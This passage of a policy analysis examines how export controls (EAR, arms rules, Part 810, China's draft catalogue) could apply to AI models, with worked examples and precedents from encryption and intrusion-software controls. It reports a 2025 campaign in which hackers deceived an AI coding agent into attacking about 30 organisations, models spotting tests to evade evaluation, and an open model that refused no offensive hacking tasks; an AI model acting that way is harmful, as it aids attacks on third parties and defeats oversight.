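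If a company trains a vision model for both crop surveys and a listed military drone, and its early business plans mention both uses, the model falls outside any entry that depends on the phrase. If the company then fine-tunes a copy for the drone alone, the early plans probably won't keep the copy outside those entries, because the copy itself was developed only for military use.

BIS's notes on hardware suggest how it might treat AI updates. Under those notes, a product stays in production when its reliability improves, but a new version that changes its basic capability returns to development. If BIS treated AI the same way, a developer might need new records for every major release. This reasoning doesn't apply to entries that don't use the phrase, such as the munitions entry on swarming drones.

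The matching test for know-how under the EAR is whether it is "required", which limits a control to the portion of a technology that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Production methods A, B and C can reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets the product to 400. Only D and E count as "required", although the manufacturer needs all five methods to make the controlled product.

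An AI developer might similarly give a foreign firm its general training code, a library of labelled pictures and a special method for seeing through smoke. If only the method brings the firm's camera system up to the listed level, only the method counts as required technology. The test covers much more when an entry has no performance figure. For a military aircraft, any technology peculiar to making the aircraft military counts, "regardless of significance".

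Both tests require a special connection between the software or know-how and the controlled item. A general-purpose model may help an engineer with most of the work on a listed product without being peculiarly responsible for anything.

### Published files and fundamental research

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists two exceptions to the EAR's exemption for published software. Some encryption software stays controlled after publication unless its developer meets certain conditions. A file that someone can load straight into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun also stays controlled.

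These exceptions are useful precedents for keeping export controls on published model weights. The comparison with gun files works best for AI that operates a machine directly. A protein-design model is further from a finished weapon, because its user still has to make the protein and test it.

The arms rules have an older and narrower exclusion, for information in the "public domain". It covers information available through channels such as newsstands, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States, but the internet isn't listed. Information released in any other way counts as public domain only if the relevant government department approved the release first. A developer who posted the weights of a network trained to steer a missile might therefore be committing an unlicensed export, whereas posting a dual-use program would normally free it from control.

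BIS also excludes the results of fundamental research from the EAR, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and are free to publish. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a paper to protect patents or its own confidential information. But if the laboratory decides to keep a model secret, the model becomes subject to the EAR, though the exclusion can apply again once the restrictions on publication end. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled software that researchers receive for their work.

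The State Department's arms rules exclude research from control only if it takes place at an accredited American university or college. A company's AI laboratory therefore cannot use that exclusion, though it can use BIS's.

### A protein-design model for a foreign university

If a team in Boston trains a model to design proteins and posts the weights for anyone to download, the model is outside the EAR. The team needs no licence to share it with a university in Brazil, even though Brazil isn't in the Australia Group. This is true whether the model designs laundry enzymes or toxins. The main remaining limit is the rule against Americans knowingly supporting a biological weapon.

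The team can also send the model to its Brazilian co-authors before publication. According to BIS, this holds even if a partner is on the Entity List, provided the collaboration stays within fundamental research.

Now suppose a corporate sponsor wants the weights kept secret and the team has built the model to run a listed DNA synthesizer. Because the weights are unpublished, the model is subject to the EAR, and the existing entry for synthesizer software, ECCN 2D352, probably covers it. Sending the file to Brazil would then require a licence. The team could avoid applying for one by publishing the model, which would make it available to everyone, including the recipients in Brazil.

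The Brazilian scientists would get much the same help if they instead sent requests to a server in Boston, but BIS's older opinions suggest that the team would then need no licence. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic took a different view of remote access.

A file that needs a yearly licence key falls between the two arrangements. BIS controls a key in the same way as the software it unlocks. If BIS later restricted the university, the team would need permission to renew the key, so officials could stop the team from using a model that was already on Brazilian computers.

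### A reactor simulator for a foreign utility

A company in Pittsburgh has trained a reactor simulator on private operating data and wants to license it to a power company in Thailand. The simulator isn't on the munitions list, but Part 810 covers it. Thailand joined the list of generally authorised countries in June 2026, so the seller doesn't have to apply for permission.

Since November, however, BIS has required a licence to send Thailand the advanced American chips that the utility might need to run the simulator. Within five months, the Energy Department made it easier to share nuclear know-how with Thailand and BIS made it harder to send the computers. Their reasons are compatible, since the Energy Department considers the risk of nuclear proliferation and BIS worries that someone will divert the chips to China.

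The seller could need permission from both agencies to sell to a country without general authorisation. If the sale included reactor control equipment, the seller could also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Hosting the simulator in Pittsburgh and giving users remote access would avoid the chip licence because nothing would have to be shipped. The Energy Department's requirement might still apply, because the department controls assistance as well as files.

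### A drone-coordination agent from China

In the last example, a company in Shenzhen has used American chips to train an agent to coordinate 80 surveillance drones. The company wants to sell the agent to an army in a third country.

The agent does what the swarming entry on the American munitions list describes, but the State Department has little to license if no American product or know-how is involved. Americans would still need permission to help tune the agent, which would count as providing a defence service, and would have to register with the department to broker the sale.

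Training the agent on American chips doesn't by itself make it subject to the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule covered some foreign weights on that basis, even after someone abroad had fine-tuned them, but that coverage depended on an entry for model weights that no longer exists. If the agent contains no controlled American software, the Shenzhen company can sell it as a file without an American licence.

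Selling the agent inside a physical controller may change whether US export controls apply. BIS generally claims jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment if controlled American parts account for more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for a few destinations, including Iran and Cuba. Parts count as controlled if exporting them separately to the same destination would require a licence.

If the controller sells for $20,000 and contains $6,000 worth of such chips, the American share is 30% and BIS has jurisdiction. If a better agent allows the company to charge $30,000 for the same box, the share falls to 20% and BIS loses jurisdiction for most countries. The more capable product would be less likely to need an American licence. Certain items, such as some military parts, count however small their share.

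China's Announcement No. 48 also currently requires the company to register the export if one of the listed technologies covers the agent. If the draft catalogue takes effect unchanged, the company might need a licence because the agent is advanced. It might be unable to export the agent at all if the ban on defence agents also covers agents for foreign armies. The draft also doesn't make clear whether 80 drones count as 80 agents.

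The company can satisfy two licence requirements by waiting for both approvals, but it cannot obey both governments if one demands something that the other forbids. BIS can require information from companies abroad, check a buyer before granting a licence and inspect equipment after delivery. If China had banned exports of the agent's technology, a detailed answer to BIS's questions could itself be an illegal export.

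The company could avoid the conflict before the sale by giving up the deal, but after delivery it might have to choose which law to break. BIS's rules expressly provide that obeying foreign law doesn't excuse anyone from obeying American law, or the reverse.

| Transaction | Regime | Trigger | Regulator | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model with published weights | Outside the EAR | None for the file | None for the file | No licence |
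| Private protein model made for a listed DNA synthesizer, sent to Brazil | EAR list | Function and destination | BIS | Licence for the file; remote use probably free but unsettled |
| Reactor simulator for Thailand | Part 810 | Reactor know-how | Energy Department | Already authorised |
| Advanced chips for the Thai simulator | EAR list | Chip and destination | BIS | Licence |
| The same simulator and chips for a country without general authorisation | Part 810, and the EAR if the chips need a licence there | Know-how, chip and destination | Energy Department and BIS | Possibly two permissions |
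| Chinese drone agent sold as a file | Outside the EAR | None without controlled US software | None in the United States | No American licence |
| Chinese drone agent inside a controller | EAR | More than 25% controlled US parts for most countries | BIS | Licence may be necessary, depending on the buyer |
| Chinese drone agent in either form | China's technology catalogue, as drafted | Complexity or defence purpose | Ministry of Commerce | Registration now if covered; later a licence or a ban |

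### Three ways to design a control

The usefulness of a separate AI regime depends on whether it would replace some of these permissions or add to them. Governments could add AI entries to their existing lists, create a stand-alone licence, or have every regulator use the same definition.

New list entries would be the easiest to implement. For example, BIS could list software specially designed to help a virus escape immunity, and exporters would classify it using the tests they already know. The order of review would normally keep the same item off two American lists, and other supplier states could copy the text, as they did for synthesizer software. This approach also fits Cremean's view that any new control on AI software should be narrow.

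But a new entry would have the same limits as the rest of the system. The Boston team could still publish its model, and lawyers would still argue about remote use. A chatbot that gave the same help would probably not be specially designed for anything. List entries therefore work well for specialised tools that companies keep private but poorly for general or open models.

A stand-alone licence could apply to the dangerous use, whether the customer downloads a model or logs in to one. It would treat the two versions of the Brazilian arrangement alike, and could also close the gap that CSET identified for purely domestic work.

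The reactor simulator would then need an AI licence as well as whatever the Energy Department and BIS require. Congress could prevent this duplication by giving one agency sole authority, much as the arms rules leave nuclear matters to other agencies. It could also let one licence cover the whole sale. The State Department can already do this for some dual-use items that accompany munitions, so the exporter doesn't have to apply to BIS separately.

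Either solution would require agencies to give up some control. The Energy Department would be reluctant to let an AI office approve reactor software, and the office would need nuclear specialists to review it well. If the office accepted the Energy Department's decisions, it would add little in the nuclear field. A stand-alone licence therefore makes most sense if it is limited to uses that no existing agency covers.

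With a shared definition, the agencies would keep their powers but agree on what counts as, say, an AI application for designing biological weapons. A company could classify its product once and give every regulator the same answer. BIS's *“Specially Designed” Definition* (2012) proposed a definition that would match the State Department's "as much as possible". The two texts are now very close, so agencies can align their definitions when they want to.

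BIS and the State Department have only partly aligned their export rules. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* proposed changes to terms including "published" and "fundamental research", partly for consistency with the State Department's arms rules. BIS's current definition of "published" was adopted in 2016 and covers internet posting, while the State Department's equivalent still refers to newsstands and second-class mail.

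Even if the regimes' definitions matched perfectly, the Thai utility's supplier would still have to deal with two agencies, because a definition doesn't decide who grants permission. The agencies also have different concerns, so a definition broad enough for all of them might cover far too much, and a drafting mistake in it would affect every regime at once. Agreeing on the meaning of particular technical terms would be safer than writing one definition of dangerous AI.

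None of these designs would stop American and Chinese law from making conflicting demands on the Shenzhen company. BIS reduces such overlap for some foreign chipmaking equipment by not applying its strictest rule on American content if the country that first exported the equipment has put it on its own control list. Japan listed equipment of this kind in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

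A similar arrangement for AI could work among allies that trust each other's licensing decisions. Extending it to China would let the Chinese government decide which foreign armies may buy a drone agent that runs on American chips, and the US government is unlikely to agree to that.

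## Whether controls on AI applications can be enforced

To enforce an export control, officials need something they can check. With a machine tool, they can open the crate, compare the machine with its paperwork, and visit the buyer's factory a year later to see whether it is still there. An AI model usually crosses the border as a file of numbers sent over an encrypted connection, and officials can't tell from the file what the buyer wants it for.

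Even if officials obtained the file and tested it, they might learn little, because the dangerous application may not exist yet. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often adapt general-purpose models to particular fields, and that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. A customer can import a general model and later turn it into a specialised tool through further training or just instructions. The report also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, so an inspector's tests could miss a dangerous ability.

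Enforcers can more easily see the business around a model, such as contracts, payments, customer accounts and rented chips. This evidence helps them punish an American exporter, but a foreign buyer who breaks a promise about end use is harder to punish. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the options for arms exports: prosecution in American courts, a ban on further purchases, diplomatic pressure, and a lawsuit by the seller for breach of contract. It calls these methods "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow", although governments do use them. A ban on further purchases could work well against a company that depends on a hosted model, but it would matter much less to someone who already has the weights.

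### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States has required export licences for general-purpose software before. It once treated nearly all encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, as a munition. According to the National Research Council, officials knew that intelligence agencies would eventually lose much of their ability to read foreign messages, and they wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption. They also wanted to learn what companies were building, which exporters had to disclose to get a licence.

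The government measured the strength of encryption mainly by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government gave up most of its limits between 1996 and 2000.

| Date | Change |
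|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys moves to lighter Commerce Department rules |
| October 1996 | The government announces that companies may export 56-bit products if they agree to develop a way to recover the keys |
| 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products to most countries after one review, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Companies may export products of any key length to most non-government customers after a review |
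| October 2000 | The government largely stops treating government buyers differently in 23 countries, including EU members |

Software companies argued that making separate domestic and foreign versions was impractical, and that foreigners could increasingly buy strong encryption elsewhere. It's hard to say how much the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, because demand was growing and other countries had their own suppliers.

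The episode does show that a government can make ordinary software companies comply, at least when it can test their products. To check a 40-bit product, the State Department sent the company some data and a key. The company encrypted the data and returned the result, which officials compared with the correct answer. Officials cannot run a comparable test to find out whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent.

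Officials also exempted products of any strength made only for banking or money transactions. This early exemption based on application was workable because a payment product does one job for customers who are easy to identify. A vaccine laboratory is also easy to identify, but a general model it buys can do many other jobs.

The encryption controls could tolerate more evasion than weapons controls can. An intelligence agency benefits if most foreigners use weak encryption, even if a few get strong products. A control meant to prevent a chemical attack can fail if it misses one customer. However, delaying encryption made ordinary people's messages less secure, while delaying software that tunes enrichment centrifuges would do the public very little harm.

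### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to control surveillance tools in 2013, after the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western tools against dissidents. The members defined intrusion software as code that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems that operate this software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

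That wording also covered defensive work. Security researchers often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, then send it to the company that can fix it. Under the American version of the entry that BIS proposed in May 2015, sending such an exploit abroad or sharing it with a foreign national could have required a licence. The security companies Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition also covered ordinary protective software.

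The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), and the US government asked the other members to narrow the text. They refused in 2016 but agreed to three changes in December 2017. The revised entry covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, exempts technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and excludes products limited to basic updates. The American version took effect in January 2022, about eight years after the original agreement.

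Evidence on compliance is mixed. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a company that sold exploits, responded to the 2013 entry by limiting sales to approved government agencies in approved countries. But Hinck notes that revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU put intrusion software on its own list. A member of the American negotiating group wrote in The Hill that every other Wassenaar country had already adopted the 2013 controls. Since security research in those countries didn't stop, either critics had overestimated the damage or officials were applying the entry lightly.

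The revised American rule appears to require little paperwork. For the related list entries that already existed, BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020, worth about $39 million, and expected 120 of them to need a licence. At the official estimate of half an hour per application, the paperwork would take about 60 hours. This total excludes the new entries and the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence.

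The rule costs little, partly because a licence exception covers most destinations. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. The owner's permission fairly clearly separates a hired tester from a thief. Biology has no equivalent test, since two laboratories could study the same virus with their governments' approval, one for a vaccine and one for a weapon.

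The precedent is a good reason to expect that an AI control based on function will also restrict defenders unless its drafters consult them first. It applies best to malicious-code tools and models of dangerous viruses, which many legitimate researchers need. It is much less relevant to software for enrichment plants, because that software has few buyers and there is little reason to share it freely.

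### What happens when developers publish the weights

Officials enforcing controls on encryption and intrusion software could usually find a seller, but once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can pass on copies and the developer loses most of its control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer can no longer monitor every user, ban dangerous users or withdraw the model.

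The last good opportunity for control therefore comes before release. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced a voluntary two-week delay in releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

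How much a control on closed models can achieve depends on how soon an open model catches up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a public closed model reached a general score to when the weights of an open model with the same score were released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both general ability and hacking.

| Ability | Open models compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
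|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out in November 2026; 93 days by 3 December | Raschka |
| General | Leading open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, as of October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate because developers can tune a model to public questions. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would widen the gap.

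None of these figures measures help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The closest evidence, on biology, comes from an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Its answers don't prove that it would make an attack easier, but a regulator couldn't rely on it to refuse such requests.

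The cost of running an open model does little to prevent misuse. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. Most people would have to rent the chips for a model that size, so an enforcer could question the cloud company. This advantage may be temporary, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best systems within a year or less.

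### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 the British and American governments showed how quickly officials can assess an open model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and its British counterpart published a joint assessment that covered only cyber capability.

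One test gave AI models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and scored how far each model got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

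The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route through it.

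The evaluators turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between the open and closed models may therefore be smaller for an attacker than it is in the scores.

The assessment gave network defenders a few days' warning but gave neither government a way to stop the release. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. An American application control would have faced the same difficulty, because Moonshot was in China and needed no American permission to publish its own model. A licensing officer also couldn't determine from the results whether Kimi K3 would help someone make a pathogen or a poison.

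### What an enforcer can still check

Hosted services are easier to supervise because a rule could require providers to verify customers and keep records of what they ask. Providers would then already know which users were foreign, which Anthropic did not know in June 2026.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, persuaded the company's coding agent that they were doing defensive security testing. They used it against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic detected the campaign that September. The hackers' stated purpose was useless as a check, but the company could see what they were doing and act on it. People running a weapons programme could lie just as easily on a licence application, so a provider would have to compare customers' actual use with their stated purpose.

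Keeping such records creates a security risk, because a company that stores conversations about viruses or reactors also stores its customers' unpublished research, which a thief or a foreign government might want. Identity checks would shut out some legitimate users who lack the right documents. A rule limited to sensitive functions would reduce both problems.

In biology, enforcers can also check what people order. Many large companies that make DNA have voluntarily screened orders since an industry group formed in 2009. They compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and, if it matches, ask who the customer is and why they want it. A US policy issued in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it.

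Voluntary screening has worked unevenly. In an FBI-approved test, Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders. That is poor compliance, even though buying separate pieces was legal. The screening software looks more promising. After the Microsoft-led team and its partners updated it, it caught about 97% of the AI-redesigned proteins that were most likely to work. If screening were a legal duty, checked with regular test orders, inspectors could verify it much more easily than a model's purpose.

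Controls on physical materials work best in the nuclear field, because inspectors can measure and account for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Chemical precursors are harder to control because many have large civilian markets. Biological material is harder still, since an organism can multiply from a tiny sample. Military software may involve nothing physical to control. For example, an army that already owns drones can add a targeting program without buying anything an inspector would notice.

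BIS would also need enough staff. It is a small agency, with several hundred employees and a budget of about $191 million in 2024. In the early 2020s it handled roughly 40,000 licence applications a year. BIS forecast that the January 2025 laboratory-equipment rule would add about 3% to that workload. But if a chatbot had ten million foreign users and one in a thousand needed a licence, BIS would receive 10,000 more applications, an increase of a quarter. BIS also has only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. An officer who visits a buyer can confirm that a machine is still there but cannot rule out that someone has copied a file.

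### Delay, deterrence and the burden on lawful users

Supporters of controls can reasonably say that a control doesn't have to work forever. American officials never expected to stop strong encryption permanently, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A control can also deter companies with a reputation and assets to lose, as VUPEN's response suggests.

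Delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, but a government would struggle to develop and stockpile a new vaccine that quickly. Even against hacking, defenders may have less time than it seems. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received them, across six releases and for roughly $1,000 each. Sending users the fixes sooner would help against every such model, whether or not it had a licence.

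Reviews could also use up the lead they are meant to protect. The Senate's 2024 bill would have given officials 90 days to examine a new model. If they had started reviewing Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which later matched it, would have been public 26 days before the review ended. Two models with the same general score may differ greatly in chemistry or biology, so the review could still find something useful. But officials would need to know about those differences before deciding that a delay was worthwhile.

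Critics say that lawful users bear most of the burden, and the precedents partly support this. Encryption companies lost sales that foreign suppliers could take, and the 2013 intrusion-software wording threatened the work of people who fix security flaws. The burden depends mainly on how many ordinary transactions a rule covers. A licence requirement for a few private tools that tune centrifuges or redesign dangerous viruses would affect few people, and it could delay the tools' spread for years if nobody published an equivalent.

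A licence requirement for a general model would also affect hospitals and translators. If an open model can do the same work, many of them could download it instead of waiting for a licence. The few users with bad intentions could do the same, and they would then leave the hosted service, where the provider might have noticed them.
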